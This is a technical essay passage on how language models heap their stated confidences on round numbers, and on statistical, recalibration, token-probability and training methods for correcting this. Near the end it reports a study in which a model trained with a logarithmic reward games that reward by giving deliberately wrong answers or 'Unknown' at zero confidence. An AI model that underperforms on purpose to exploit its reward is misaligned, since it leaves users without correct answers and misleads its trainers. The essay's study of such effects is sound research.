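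The logarithm of the odds spreads out the top of the scale even more evenly:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On a natural log-odds scale, 90% is 2.2, 95% is 2.9 and 99% is 4.6, so the step from 95% to 99% is more than twice as large as the step from 90% to 95%. However, models would have to convert their confidence to an unfamiliar scale, which they did poorly when the range was 3 to 38.

A question in two steps could test more directly whether a model has a finer belief. The model would first choose a band, such as 90% to 100%, and then a number within it. The researcher would calculate AUROC only for the answers in that band. If the model's beliefs were calibrated and evenly spread over the band, the second number would have an AUROC of

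½ + 0.10 / (12 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.68

If the model had no finer belief and made up the second number, the AUROC would be about 0.5.

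## Demographic corrections for heaping and what they can restore

A new answer scale helps only researchers who can ask the questions again. Demographers can rarely repeat a census, so they correct the answers they have. One statistical method, de-heaping, estimates the smooth distribution behind heaped reports. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in 400 answers, when its belief was 93% for half of them and 97% for the other half. De-heaping may show that the beliefs were spread around 95%, but it cannot show which answers had the 97% beliefs.

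### Smoothing over age groups

The simplest correction adds single ages up into five-year groups. People who round 41 or 42 down to 40 stay in the group from 40 to 44, so their rounding no longer matters. People who round 38 or 39 up to 40 still land in the wrong group, which makes the groups that start with a multiple of ten too large. A United Nations formula evens this out by mixing each group with two neighbours on either side:

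smoothed N₀ = (−N₋₂ + 4 × N₋₁ + 10 × N₀ + 4 × N₊₁ − N₊₂) / 16

Here N₀ is the size of the group, N₋₁ and N₊₁ are the sizes of the groups just below and above it, and so on. If five successive groups have 1,200, 900, 1,100, 750 and 900 people, the middle one shrinks from 1,100 to 969. The demographer can then divide each group into single years along a smooth curve.

This formula works poorly for confidence reports because it needs five groups of five points. In Dai and Wang's quizzes, the middle 90% of each model's reports spanned only 7 to 12 points, or about two or three groups, and there are no groups above 100.

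A researcher could instead fit a smooth curve to the single values, but must then decide how smooth to make it. Camarda, Eilers and Gampe (2017) tried this in *Modelling trends in digit preference patterns*, using the weights that American women in their forties reported in a health survey. A smoothing strength of 1,000,000, chosen by eye, gave a plausible curve. A standard automatic criterion gave a strength of about 0.04, and the resulting curve followed every heap. The heaps are real features of the reports, so a method based only on good fit will keep them.

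### The penalized composite link model

Camarda, Eilers and Gampe (2008), in *Modelling general patterns of digit preference*, had already proposed a way around this problem, which is to model the heaps separately. Their penalized composite link model treats the observed counts as a smooth distribution from which some reports have moved to neighbouring values. Let γ(k) be the number of people whose true value is k, and p(k→i) the share of them who report i instead. The expected number of reports of i is

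μ(i) = γ(i) × (1 − Σ p(i→k)) + Σ p(k→i) × γ(k)

Suppose a model's belief is 94% on 100 questions, 95% on 110 and 96% on 120, and 60% of the 94s and 96s move to 95 when the model reports them. The expected counts of reported 94s, 95s and 96s are then 40, 242 and 48. The analyst sees only these counts and has to recover the original 100, 110 and 120.

The method alternates between two steps. Given the shares that move, it looks for the smooth distribution that maximizes

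log-likelihood − (λ/2) × (sum of squared third differences of ln γ)

The log-likelihood measures how well the distribution explains the counts, and the term after it penalizes roughness. Given the smooth distribution, a regression estimates the shares that move, and a second penalty shrinks the unimportant shares to zero. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle. The analyst sets the strength of both penalties with the criterion that failed for plain smoothing. That criterion works here because the model can explain the heaps by movement without bending the curve to fit them.

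The penalties are essential because the data alone can't determine the answer. A scale from 0 to 100 gives 101 counts, but even if reports move by only one point, there are 101 true values and 200 shares of moved reports to estimate. Many combinations fit equally well, and the penalties favour a smooth one with little movement. If a model really had many beliefs of exactly 95%, the method would probably treat them as heaping.

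Camarda and colleagues simulated 6,770 observations in which 60% of the observations at values neighbouring 10, 20 and 30 moved to those three values. Their method recovered the smooth distributions well and found no movement to other values. It did less well on 24,000 self-reported weights, where some of the estimated shares of people who moved were above 1. That would mean that more people moved from 149 to 150 pounds than weighed 149 pounds.

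The strength of the heaping probably explains this. If everyone rounds to the nearest five, each multiple of five holds five times its smooth count. A correction model that allows answers to move by only one point would have to take the excess from the two neighbouring values, and the excess is twice what they would hold together. Most language models heap almost this strongly in quizzes, so a researcher would have to allow movement over at least two points.

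A value between two heaps could move to either one, so a belief of 93% might be reported as 90 or 95. Camarda and colleagues tried an extension that allowed for this on the birth weights of about 9,000 babies, where nurses might record 2,343 grams as 2,340 or 2,345. It worked on simulated data, but on the real weights it always favoured the value ending in 0, partly because too few babies had any given weight. Confidence data would have a similar problem, since very few reports fall between the heaps.

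### Likelihoods for coarse data

Heitjan and Rubin developed a more general theory in *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (1991). They call data coarse if the researcher learns only that a value lies in some set, such as the ages from 38 to 42. If the data are coarsened at random, meaning that a given set is equally likely to be observed whichever of its values is the true one, the researcher can add up the probabilities of the values in the set and ignore how the coarsening came about.

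Heaped confidences violate this condition in two ways. The researcher sees one number rather than the set of values it could represent, so a 95 could be exact or rounded. The chance of rounding also probably depends on the belief itself, since survey respondents give finer answers near the ends of the scale.

Wang and Heitjan therefore modelled the rounding itself in 2008, using the numbers of cigarettes that people said they smoked in a day. In their model, each person has a true count and one of four habits: reporting exactly, or rounding to the nearest 5, 10 or 20. Someone who smoked 14 cigarettes reports 14, 15, 10 or 20, depending on the habit. The probability of a report y is a sum over all the pairs of a true count w and a habit g that would produce it:

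P(y) = Σ P(w) × P(g given w)

The same sum works for confidences. Suppose a model reports exactly 20% of the time, rounds to the nearest five 50% of the time and to the nearest ten 30% of the time, and its beliefs are evenly spread between 85% and 100%. Exact reporting brings one belief to 90, rounding to fives brings five, and rounding to tens brings about ten. Relative to the frequency of a single belief, the counts should be

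reports of 90: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.7

reports of 95: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.7

A reporter like this would say 90 about twice as often as 95. GPT-5.2 reported 95 more often than any other value. If it rounds at all, either it seldom rounds to tens or its beliefs cluster near 95, but the calculation does not show which.

Heitjan and Rubin, in *Inference from coarse data via multiple imputation with application to age heaping* (1990), added other information about each case. They had heaped ages for Tanzanian children, along with each child's sex and body measurements. From these they drew several plausible true ages for each child, which is called multiple imputation. A small child with a reported age of 24 months would tend to get a lower age than a tall one. The analyst repeats the analysis with each of the m sets of ages, averages the results, and computes the uncertainty as

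total variance = average variance within a set + (1 + 1/m) × variance between sets

The last term keeps the analyst from treating guessed ages as if they were known.

### Testing the assumptions against a diary

All of these methods rely on assumptions about how people report. Wang, Shiffman and colleagues (2012), in *Truth and memory*, point out that the 2008 model assumed without evidence that every number not divisible by five was accurate and that every round number was a rounded true count. They could check these assumptions with data from 236 smokers, who recorded each cigarette in an electronic diary as they smoked it for 16 days. At three clinic visits, the smokers also recalled how many they had smoked on each day since the last visit.

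The recalled cigarette counts heaped at multiples of 10 and 20, while the diary counts showed almost no heaping. Average consumption correlated at 0.77 between the two, so recall was a fairly good guide to who smoked more. But within one person, daily counts correlated at only 0.29. Wang and colleagues concluded that misremembering and rounding both distorted the recalled counts considerably. Correcting only for rounding would therefore leave much of the error in place. Similarly, undoing a model's rounding would not correct its overconfidence.

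Crawford, Weiss and Suchard (2015), in *Sex, Lies and Self-Reported Counts*, include both kinds of error in what is known as a birth-death process. A report starts at the true count k and moves up or down by one at random for a fixed time. It moves at the rates

up: a × (1 + k) + b × (k mod 5)

down: a × k + b × (−k mod 5)

"mod 5" gives the remainder after division by 5, a sets the amount of misremembering, and b sets the strength of the pull towards multiples of five. At 49 the upward pull is 4b and the downward pull is b, so the report will probably move to 50. The process can also stop near a round number, so someone with a true count of 93 might report 99. Applying the process to 100 minus the report would make more sense for confidences, because errors grow with the count and stated confidences are most finely graded near 100.

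Crawford and colleagues used 816 reports in which 175 young people with HIV gave their number of sexual partners in the past three months. The table shows estimates, converted from the published coefficients, of an educational programme's effect on that number under four models of reporting.

| Model of reporting | Change in partners | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every report is accurate | −21% | −43% to +5% |
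| Rounding only (Wang and Heitjan's model) | −16% | −39% to +11% |
| Birth-death process, misremembering only | −72% | −87% to −45% |
| Birth-death process, misremembering and heaping | −66% | −83% to −36% |

Crawford and colleagues suggest that heaping can hide important effects. But the programme's effect is just as clear in the model with misremembering and no heaping, so correcting for heaping did not reveal it. The choice of reporting model changed the estimate by a factor of four. Wang and Heitjan's model fits better on one of the paper's two measures and the birth-death process fits better on the other, so the heaped data did not show which model was right.

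Allen, Griffith and colleagues (2017) state in *Proximity and gravity* that heaped data alone usually don't allow a robust estimate of how the heaping arose. They used paired precise and heaped counts from smokers to estimate how the chance of reporting a number depends on its distance from the true count and on how attractive the number itself is. *Model-based imputation of latent cigarette counts using data from a calibration study* (2016) describes how researchers can use such paired data to fill in precise counts for studies that have only heaped ones.

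There is no obvious equivalent of a diary against which to check the confidences a language model reports. LifeEval supplies the true probability for each question, but a reported confidence can differ from it because the model rounded or because its estimate was wrong.

### Rounded answers as intervals

Manski and Molinari proposed a more cautious method, which replaces each rounded answer with the range of beliefs it could stand for. Giustinelli and colleagues give the example of a person who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about personal finances. This person seems to round to multiples of 5 near the ends of the scale and to multiples of 10 in the middle. The method therefore converts the answers to the intervals 2.5–7.5, 25–35, 55–65 and 82.5–87.5, with no assumption about where in each interval the belief lies.

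The results are also ranges. Suppose 20% of a model's reports are 100, 40% are 95 and the rest are 90 or lower, all rounded to the nearest five. The share of beliefs above 96% is then between 20% and 60%, because a report of 95 could come from a belief on either side of 96%. The share above 92.5% is exactly 60%, because 92.5% is the boundary between beliefs rounded to 90 and those rounded to 95.

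Wide ranges can still be enough to answer a question. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence on LifeEval was 26.8 points above its accuracy. If it rounded to the nearest five, its average belief was at least 24.3 points too high.

The method works only if the inferred rounding habit is right. Qwen3-32B gave 95 for more than half of the film-review sentences but sometimes reported 98. If rounding is inferred from a reporter's finest answers, the 98s imply that the model rounds to the nearest point near the top of the scale, and each 95 would become an interval from 94.5 to 95.5. Allowing any amount of rounding would instead give every answer the interval from 0 to 100, which, as Giustinelli and colleagues note, removes all the information.

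### Why a corrected report cannot rank answers better

Suppose the beliefs behind the 400 reports of 95 are calibrated. Of the 200 answers with a belief of 93%, 186 are right, and of the 200 with a belief of 97%, 194 are right. An analyst could leave the reports unchanged, spread them evenly over the values from 93 to 97, or learn the exact split and assign 93 to a random half and 97 to the rest.

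| Confidence used | Share above 95% | Brier score | AUROC within the heap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true beliefs | 50% | 0.0471 | 0.61 |
| 95 for every answer | 0% | 0.0475 | 0.50 |
| Random values from 93 to 97 | 40% | 0.0477 | 0.50 on average |
| 93 or 97 at random | 50% | 0.0479 | 0.50 on average |

The last row has exactly the right distribution but the worst Brier score, because it assigns 97 to equal numbers of weaker and stronger answers. This raises the squared error by 0.02² = 0.0004.

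The same limit holds for any correction. Let R be the report and U a new score that a fixed formula computes from R, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Anyone who knows R learns nothing more about the answer from U:

P(right | R, U) = P(right | R)

By the data processing inequality, U therefore can't carry more information about correctness than R does. De-heaping uses the whole set of reports to choose the formula, but it still applies the same formula to two answers with the same report.

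Random jitter, the simplest case, adds a small random number to each report, which breaks all the ties without changing the order of different values. Each tied pair of a right and a wrong answer then has a 50% chance of being ordered correctly. AUROC already counts a tie as half correct, so its expected value stays the same. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers at 90, 95 and 100, AUROC would still vary by about 0.012 from run to run, so the best of 20 runs would typically look about 0.02 better than the original.

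A smooth histogram is no evidence that a correction has recovered anything. Camarda and colleagues found no trace of digit preference in the body mass index they computed from heavily rounded weights. The index divides weight by the square of height, so people who all report 150 pounds get different values if their heights differ, but their weights are still rounded.

### Uses that remain

De-heaping can still help with questions about a whole set of reports. Two models might have the same beliefs, but if one rounds to fives and the other to tens, their histograms will look different. A researcher who models both kinds of rounding can check whether one underlying distribution would explain both histograms.

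Averages need correction less often, because upward and downward rounding mostly cancel. When they don't, the correction can be fragile. Shook-Sa, Hudgens and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure Effects on Count Outcomes with Observational Data*, studied how imprisonment affects the number of cigarettes women smoke. For the case where rounding doesn't depend on the true count, they correct an average with

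corrected average = average report + ((1 − π) / π) × (average report − average rounded report)

Here π is the share of people who report exactly, and the last term is the average after the analyst rounds every report. When only 7% of a model's reports are exact, the correction multiplies the difference between the original and rounded averages by about 13. If 6% of the reports are 98 and the rest are multiples of five, rounding the 98s to 100 raises the average by 0.12 points, but the corrected average is 1.6 points lower than the original. The correction therefore depends almost entirely on how representative those few 98s are.

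Heaping can distort the share above a threshold more than it distorts an average, because a whole heap can fall on one side of the threshold. *Coarsened data in small area estimation* (2026) mentions the poverty rate, the share of people below an income line, as an official statistic that heaping affects. Similarly, a company might want to know how many answers would need human review if it set the confidence threshold at 96%. In the example, the raw reports put all 400 answers in the heap below the threshold, spreading them evenly puts 240 below it, and the true number is 200. The company can use the corrected estimate to plan staffing, but not to identify which answers to review.

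Imputation that uses information beyond the report can get past the limit. Suppose 200 of the 95s came from arithmetic questions, where the model's belief was 97%, and 200 from history questions, where it was 93%. Knowing the subject would fully separate the two groups and raise AUROC within the heap from 0.50 to 0.61. But the gain comes from knowing the subject, and a researcher who knows which past answers were right can predict correctness directly from the report and the subject, without first estimating a hidden belief. The imputed number may also differ from the model's belief, since a subject can predict errors that the model did not expect.

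### Heaps at the ceiling and default answers

De-heaping assumes that the reports in a heap came from nearby values. This is hard to justify for a heap at the top of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68.4% of the quiz questions, and there are no higher values to help estimate how many 100s a smooth distribution would have. The curve could rise steeply towards 100 or level off below it. Some answers really are certain, and spreading their 100s over 98 and 99 makes those reports less accurate.

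Default answers cause larger errors. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 60% to 99%, but it answers 95 to half of the questions, whatever it believes. The average belief is 79.5%. De-heaping moves the 95s to nearby values such as 93 and 97, so the average of the corrected reports stays at about 87%, almost 8 points too high. The beliefs behind the default answers range down to 60%, and a method that only moves reports to nearby values can't recover them.

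If the model has no finer belief, as with Carla and her chance of rain, de-heaping adds detail that never existed. Neither the corrected distribution nor the fit shows whether the model had precise beliefs to round.

### Recalibration by value

Plain recalibration makes no assumption about hidden beliefs. The researcher takes a set of questions with known answers and replaces each reported value v with its observed accuracy:

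new confidence for v = right answers at v / reports of v

Using Dai and Wang's figures, the correction would change GPT-5.2's 95 to 85 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 100 to 79. It works equally well for rounded beliefs, default answers and coarse beliefs, because it depends only on how often the answers are right.

It also corrects a much larger error than rounding causes. Lowering GPT-5.2's 95s by 10 points reduces their average squared error by 0.10² = 0.01. Perfectly undoing a calibrated reporter's rounding to the nearest five would reduce it by only about 0.0002, a fiftieth as much.

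Heaping makes recalibration easier, because a few values get most of the data. If a value has 400 reports and 85% of them are right, its estimated accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points. With only ten reports, the standard error would be 11 points. A common remedy for rare values is to add imaginary reports that are right at the overall rate. If all four reports of 97 were right and the overall accuracy is 80%, adding ten imaginary reports gives an estimate of (4 + 8) / (4 + 10) = 86% instead of 100%.

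Recalibration can't break ties, but it can change the order of the heaps. In the example with 1,000 answers, accuracy was 94% at 90, 95% at 95 and 88% at 100, and AUROC was 0.43. Recalibration ranks the 100s lowest, which raises AUROC to 0.59. No other fixed rule that uses only the report could do better on those answers, because ranking the values by their accuracy gives the highest AUROC.

The main weakness of recalibration is that the new values depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a model reports 80 on easy and hard questions alike, much as Claude Haiku 3 did on LifeEval. If a researcher recalibrated it on questions it gets right 70% of the time, its 80s would become 70s, even on harder questions that it gets right only 40% of the time.

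### Subtracting a bias measured with random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested a related correction on language models that grade texts. It adjusts the token probabilities of the possible grades before the program computes the final grade. The method assumes that an unbiased model, asked for a random number, would pick each number equally often, so it measures bias as any departure from equal frequencies.

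They had ChatGPT write 100 versions of a request for a random whole number within the grading scale, kept the ten most predictable wordings, and averaged the probabilities that the grading model gave each number. The correction for a grade y is

B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

Here U(y) is the probability if all grades were equally likely, and P_random(y) is the average probability in the random picks. When the model grades a text, the correction changes the score l(y) of each grade:

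new P(y) = softmax(l(y) + s × B(y))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and s is a strength from 0.1 to 1 that the researchers set using human-graded examples. The final grade is the average of all possible grades, weighted by their new probabilities. In a second version of the method, the grading instructions come before the request for a random number.

Asato and colleagues compared both versions with two older corrections. Contextual calibration measures the bias by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A" in place of the text. Distribution calibration multiplies the probability of each grade y by q(y) / p(y). Here p(y) is how often the model gives that grade overall, and q(y) is how often people give it, according to a smooth curve fitted to their grades.

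Five open models graded the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the coherence of summaries, and the similarity and relatedness of sentence pairs. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human grades, multiplied by 100.

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 13.0 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
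| Summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity | 61.9 | 68.1 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness | 56.3 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

The largest gain was for sentence similarity, where the average across five models rose from 61.9 to 71.5. Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 7.45 to 47.0, contributed 7.9 of the 9.6 points. The average of the other four rose only from 75.5 to 77.6, and contextual calibration raised it to 77.3. Over all four tasks, contextual calibration and the random-number method with task instructions each came first twice.

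The strength s is also hard to set. When Asato and colleagues allowed values of s up to 10, the version with task instructions did slightly better on helpfulness and relatedness, but its correlation for summaries fell from 38.0 to 31.4.

These gains don't contradict the information limit, because the method uses the probabilities of all the grades, and two texts with the same most likely grade can have different probabilities for the other grades.

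The scales in the experiment had only five or six grades, and the method could backfire on a scale from 0 to 100. Ansari found that tuned models mostly avoid multiples of five when they pick a random number up to 100, so the correction would treat those multiples as underused and make them more likely.

Suppose a model that states its confidence gives 95 a probability of 0.50 and 92 a probability of 0.05, a ratio of 10 to 1. In random picks, it gives 95 a probability of 0.0016 and 92 a probability of 0.01. At full strength, the correction divides each confidence probability by the matching random one, so the ratio becomes

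(0.50 / 0.0016) / (0.05 / 0.01) = 62.5

The heap at 95 would grow, and multiples of ten could get a far larger boost. Asato and colleagues replace random-pick probabilities below 10⁻¹² with that value, so if the model never picks 90 at random, 90 could gain a factor of ten billion over 92.

Similarly, in their helpfulness task, four of the five models gave most answers a 3 on the scale from 0 to 4 but seldom picked 3 at random, so the correction made 3 even more common. Putting the task instructions before the request did not fix this, although it generally changed the measured bias considerably.

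Contextual calibration may suit confidences better, because it measures the bias in the task itself. A researcher would ask for the model's confidence in an empty answer to an empty question. If the output is still 95, the number can't reflect an assessment of the answer, so this tests directly for a default.

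## Recovering detail from token probabilities, repeated samples and training

If a model reports a confidence of 95 for 400 answers, no formula based on that number alone can distinguish the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Researchers can often get more detail by reading the probabilities of digits the model might have written instead, asking the same question several times, or training the model to report its confidence differently.

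### Probability-weighted confidence

Merdjanovska and colleagues keep the usual prompt but replace the written number with an average over the digits the model could have written:

confidence = 10 × Σ d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Both sums run over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose a model writes 95. For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.80, 8 a probability of 0.15 and 7 a probability of 0.05. After writing the 9, it gave 5 a probability of 0.70, 0 a probability of 0.20 and 8 a probability of 0.10. Then

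expected tens = 10 × (9 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.05) = 87.5

expected units = 5 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.10 = 4.3

and the confidence is 91.8. If the model had given the first 9 a probability of 0.99 and 8 the other 0.01, the result would be 94.2. Two answers that both have a written confidence of 95 can therefore get different scores.

The formula treats the two digits as independent, but the model might favour different units digits after an 8 than after a 9. An exact calculation would need an extra run of the model for each possible tens digit, because ordinary interfaces return probabilities only for the text the model wrote. The error is small in this example. The expected units digit after an 8 or a 7 must lie between 0 and 9, so it differs from 4.3 by at most 4.7, and the result is off by at most 0.20 × 4.7 = 0.9 points.

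A confidence of 100 causes more trouble because it has three digits. The formula would treat the 1 as the tens digit and the first 0 as the units digit, giving 10. The formula can also give the wrong result when the model writes 95. If the first digit is 9 with a probability of 0.7 and 1 with a probability of 0.3, because the model might write 100, the formula gives 66 for the tens plus 4.3 for the units, or 70.3. The correct average is about 96. Merdjanovska and colleagues do not discuss this problem. It may not have mattered on the film reviews of SST-2, where Qwen3-32B never wrote 100, but Qwen3-30B reported 100 for more than half of Dai and Wang's questions.

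Llama 4 models avoid both problems because they write each number from 0 to 100 as a single token. A researcher can multiply each number by its probability and add up the results.

### More values, slightly better ranking

With this method, Qwen3-32B produced 630 distinct confidence values on SST-2, up from 8, and between 1,466 and 2,227 on the other three datasets, up from 11 or 12. The next table compares the method with others, using averages over all four datasets. The rejection score is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve with stepwise interpolation, and the cost is relative to asking for an answer without a confidence value.

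| Method | AUROC | ECE | Rejection score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random confidences | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.652 | 1.0 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Probability-weighted confidence | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Average of four sampled confidences | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Verbalized confidence for the two best guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |

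With the extra thresholds, a user has to reject 28.1% of the 872 SST-2 sentences instead of 39.7% to get above 98% accuracy, which leaves about 100 fewer sentences to review.

Ranking improved only slightly, with AUROC rising by 0.009. AUROC measures the added information better than the rejection score does, because stepwise interpolation penalizes ties and part of the rejection score's rise comes merely from breaking them. If 30% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer were tied at first, and the other pairs kept their order, the rise in AUROC corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.009 / 0.30 = 0.53 within the heaps. If a calibrated reporter rounded to the nearest five, the unrounded values would give a higher AUROC within the heaps, 0.55 at 90 and 0.59 at 95. The digit probabilities therefore reveal little about this model's confidence in its answers beyond the number it reports.

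Weighting hardly changed calibration, because it might only lower a 95 to a 92 when the answers are right far less often than that. The ECE figures need some caution, because the paper reports 0.223 for uniformly random confidences, which should have an ECE of about 0.25 or more with the usual ten or fifteen bins, whatever the accuracy.

Asking the model for its two best guesses helped more than restoring the lost digits. It gave the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE in the table, although 93% of the resulting reports still fell on five values.

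### Averages over repeated samples

Averaging four sampled confidences gives almost the same rejection score as probability weighting but takes four times as much computation. The two methods estimate similar quantities. Suppose a model writes 95 with probability 0.6 and 85 with probability 0.4. Token probabilities give the expected report of 91 directly, while an average of four samples estimates it with a standard error of 2.4 points.

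Sampling works even when token probabilities are unavailable. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaging four samples raised the rejection score from 0.771 to 0.790 and AUROC from 0.691 to 0.705. ECE did not improve (0.184 before, 0.187 after).

Researchers can also sample answers instead of confidences. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 270 questions on facts and maths. For each question, they collected ten short answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the group sizes, called semantic entropy. It is 0 if all ten answers agree. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the confidence the model stated when it answered without reasoning. Ten answers can form groups in only 42 combinations of sizes, so semantic entropy could take at most 42 values, but these were enough to rank answers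 well.

### The mean grade and the likeliest grade

Probability weighting recovers more detail when models grade texts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They compared the most likely grade with the probability-weighted mean of all possible grades, counting a correct preference as 1 and a tie as half. The mean did better in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set.

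When the models scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without explaining their scores, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

| Grader | Scale | Pairs with the same likeliest grade | Accuracy of the mean on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 to 9 | 17% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 99 | 20% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 9 | 35% | 69% |
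| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 99 | 24% | 70% |

On the 1 to 9 scale, breaking GPT-4o's ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 3.7 percentage points, which is almost all of the 4.0-point improvement. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

A scale with eleven times as many grades did not reduce GPT-4o's ties, which suggests that its grades heaped on a few values. But the mean identified the better answer in about 70% of the tied pairs, so these graders had finer preferences than their written grades showed. In this respect they are more like Anna, who rounds a more precise belief, than Carla, who has no such belief.

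TrustJudge, the grading method of Wang and colleagues, combines a longer scale with a probability-weighted mean. The model grades out of 100, and a program converts the mean back to a five-point scale. With Llama 3.1 70B, the grades disagreed with a direct comparison in 14.9% of pairs, down from 23.3%. Grading out of 100 alone lowered the share to 17.9%, so the mean seems to account for the remaining three percentage points, again partly by breaking ties.

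### Reasoning before the number

Reasoning before grading leaves less detail to recover. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked models to explain briefly before grading, the standard deviation of the grade probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B, with grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The advantage of using the mean instead of the most likely grade also shrank, from 4.0 to 2.3 points for GPT-4o and from 7.1 to 3.1 for Llama.

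The likely reason is that the model commits itself while it writes the explanation. If it concludes that an essay is good, it will give a high grade almost every time, even if another explanation could have led to a low one. The variation in its grades has two parts:

total variance = average variance after one explanation + variance between explanations

The token probabilities show only the first part. Measuring the second requires sampling several explanations. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that averaging four samples raised Qwen3-32B's rejection score by 0.029 with reasoning and by 0.021 without it, which is consistent with this account.

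Reasoning can still make the written number more informative. When Podolak and Verma let the model reason for a few hundred tokens, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Its average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On factual questions, however, AUROC was already 0.66 without any reasoning, and Kumaran and colleagues found information in Gemma 3 27B that shaped its confidence rating before it began to write one. Podolak and Verma therefore go too far when they argue that the model has no hidden confidence to report until it has explored alternative answers.

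### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama or Qwen3 can read all of its token probabilities, including those after a reasoning trace. Commercial services differ in whether they return token probabilities, so it is worth checking the documentation for the exact model. Amazon's Bedrock service returned none for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Merdjanovska and colleagues also list OpenAI among the providers that do not return them, but Wang, Zhang and Choi used token probabilities from GPT-4o, so at least one OpenAI model has returned them.

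Some interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. These probabilities can still separate tied answers, but they leave out part of the distribution.

### Training with scoring rules

Training can change the number a model writes, so users need neither token probabilities nor extra samples. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning with the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. They called the method RLCR. Wang and colleagues later tested the same reward on Qwen3-8B.

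If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports exactly p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports its confidence honestly.

Other scoring rules can make it profitable to fail. If the reward is 1 for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, an honest report earns on average

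p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

This is negative when p is below about 0.65. A model can get 0 instead by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in Qwen2.5 3B in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. On the hardest questions of a reading test, the model's accuracy was 21% after training for correctness alone but 2% after training with the logarithmic reward. With the logarithmic reward, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but is a new default answer.

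*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by keeping each answer fixed and applying the logarithmic reward only to the confidence that followed it. The confidence scale ran from 0 to 10, so it cannot show much digit preference.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models without reinforcement learning, by minimizing

loss = Σ q(i) × (z − i/100)²

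q(i) is the probability the model gives to confidence i, for each whole number i from 0 to 100. The expected loss is provably lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true percentage chance of being right, such as 67 for a chance of 66.7%.

The table compares results before and after training. For RLCR, "before" means a model that Damani and colleagues had trained only for correctness. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from more than one paragraph.

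| Method and model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | Six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | Five datasets | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | Five datasets | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | Five datasets | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

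The rise in AUROC means the models did more than lower all their confidences by the same amount. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that RLCR's reward left AUROC unchanged in Qwen3-8B. The training questions may explain part of the difference. Damani and colleagues removed one or both essential paragraphs from two thirds of their HotpotQA training questions, which gave the model a visible reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues' maths problems contain no such cue. The model matters too, since Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 in Damani and colleagues' own HotpotQA test, a smaller improvement than Qwen2.5 7B's.

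### Whether trained models still heap

Better calibration does not require less heaping, and the best-known training papers do not show whether heaping decreased. In histograms published by Damani and colleagues, reports from the model trained with RLCR cover the whole scale, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, while almost all reports from the model trained for correctness alone fall between 0.9 and 1. However, the bars are 0.1 wide, so reports of 0.70 and 0.73 fall in the same bar. The ConfTuner paper plots accuracy by confidence band, which also hides differences within each band. Its Qwen and Ministral models were also trained on a scale from 0 to 9.

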